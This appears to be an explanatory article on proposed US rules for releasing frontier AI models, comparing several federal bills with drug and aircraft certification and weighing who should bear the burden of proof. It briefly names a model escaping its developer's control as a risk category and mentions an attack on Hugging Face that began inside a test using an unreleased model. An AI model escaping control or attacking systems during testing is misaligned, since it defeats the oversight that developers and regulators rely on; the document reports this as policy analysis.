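Under the draft bill that Anthropic pitched in October, the government could stop a model only after persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Having to convince a judge first is a weakness if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

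The American AI Security Act comes much closer to a permission rule. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that, before release, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model, its safety tests and the plans for its deployment. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

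If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, whereas a drug company must keep waiting when the FDA is late. The deadline would also limit the evidence the NSA could gather. The 2025 laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting the analysis, so the NSA would have to rely on quicker tests or on trials the developer had already run.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for the most advanced models, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide as saying that enforcement details would emerge in later discussions. It is not yet clear whether failing a test would prevent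 a release.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, reviving an idea the states had abandoned. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the act might not have applied.

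The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress also proposed a special agency, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office.

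### The position in December 2026

None of these federal bills had become law by the start of December. In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hoped the House would approve his summer AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) says the bill would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such centre, so Obernolte may have meant a different bill. (The government's existing centre has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes.)

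Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original would override state laws on the same subjects, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Her new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. By late November, she had published an outline but not the bill's text. The existing bill expires with the current Congress, so its supporters will probably have to start again in January.

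Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a mandatory rule, they would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

| Rule | Status | What the developer has to show | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
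| California SB 53 | In force | That it published a framework and follows it | Nobody, on grounds of risk alone |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Amended before taking effect | That it has safeguards against unreasonable risk | A court, if the attorney general proves a violation |
| EU code of practice | In force, voluntary | Why it considers the risks acceptable | The developer; the Commission can seek withdrawal later |
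| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary | Nothing | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | That benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (very large developers) | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Its test results, with an outside evaluation | A judge, if the government shows imminent danger |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | That it has carried out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, if it acts in time |

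### What "proven" means for a drug

A drug company has to show that its drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated group of patients. Hassett's comparison wrongly suggests that the company has to prove the drug harmless.

American law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a drug works. Researchers usually choose at random which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600.

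The evidence about rare side effects is much weaker. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could still have the reaction. The painkiller Vioxx reached the American market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA accepts some uncertainty of this kind because it can require further studies, change the label or withdraw its approval.

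The FDA can also approve a drug that is easy to use for harm. It approved fentanyl, which can easily kill, because it judged that the drug helps patients in severe pain when doctors use it properly. To limit misuse, the United States relies on prescriptions, secure storage and criminal law. A language model could therefore be approved "just like an FDA drug" even if it were very useful to a poisoner, as long as its benefits to everyone else were large enough. The FRONTIER Act's standard is similar in this respect.

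### What "proven" means for an aircraft

Aviation regulators do set a number. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They originally derived this from the accident record:

1 serious accident per million flight hours × 10% due to system failures = 1 in 10 million

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 possible catastrophic failures = 1 in a billion

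The figure of 100 was an assumption. A manufacturer can show that it meets the target without flying for a billion hours. It lists the ways each system could fail, measures how often the parts break, and calculates how often a fatal combination would occur. It must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, whatever the calculated probability.

This method works for parts that wear out at a steady rate, but a bug in software is either there or not. Regulators therefore ask for evidence of how engineers designed, reviewed and tested the software, rather than a failure probability. The requirements are strictest where a fault could bring the aircraft down. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone could not establish a failure rate this low.

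Certification can fail when it relies on a false assumption. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor repeatedly triggered a system that pushed the nose down, and Boeing had assumed pilots would react to this much faster than they did.

An AI regulator could copy aviation's combination of a numerical target, design evidence and a ban on relying on any single safeguard. But the one-in-a-billion target covers accidents, while aviation relies on passenger screening and locked cockpit doors to stop hijackers. Neither the drug regulator nor the aviation regulator asks a company to prove that no determined person could misuse its product, but a requirement to prove no uplift would ask this of an AI company.

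### Who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose experts think, after all the testing, that there is a 1 in 10 chance a new model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's draft, the government probably could not convince a judge of an imminent danger, so the company could release the model. Under a permission rule, the company would have to wait because it could not show the model was safe.

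If 100 developers were in this position, a rule that put the burden of proof on the government would allow the release of about 10 dangerous models, while one that put it on developers would delay about 90 harmless ones. The stricter rule is less harmful overall if one dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as one needless delay. This is very likely when the danger is a weapon that could start a pandemic, but not when it is a model that sometimes writes insecure code.

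The burden of proof also affects how much companies test. A company has little reason to run trials if it can wait for the government to prove danger. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to run bigger and better trials, as with equivalence testing.
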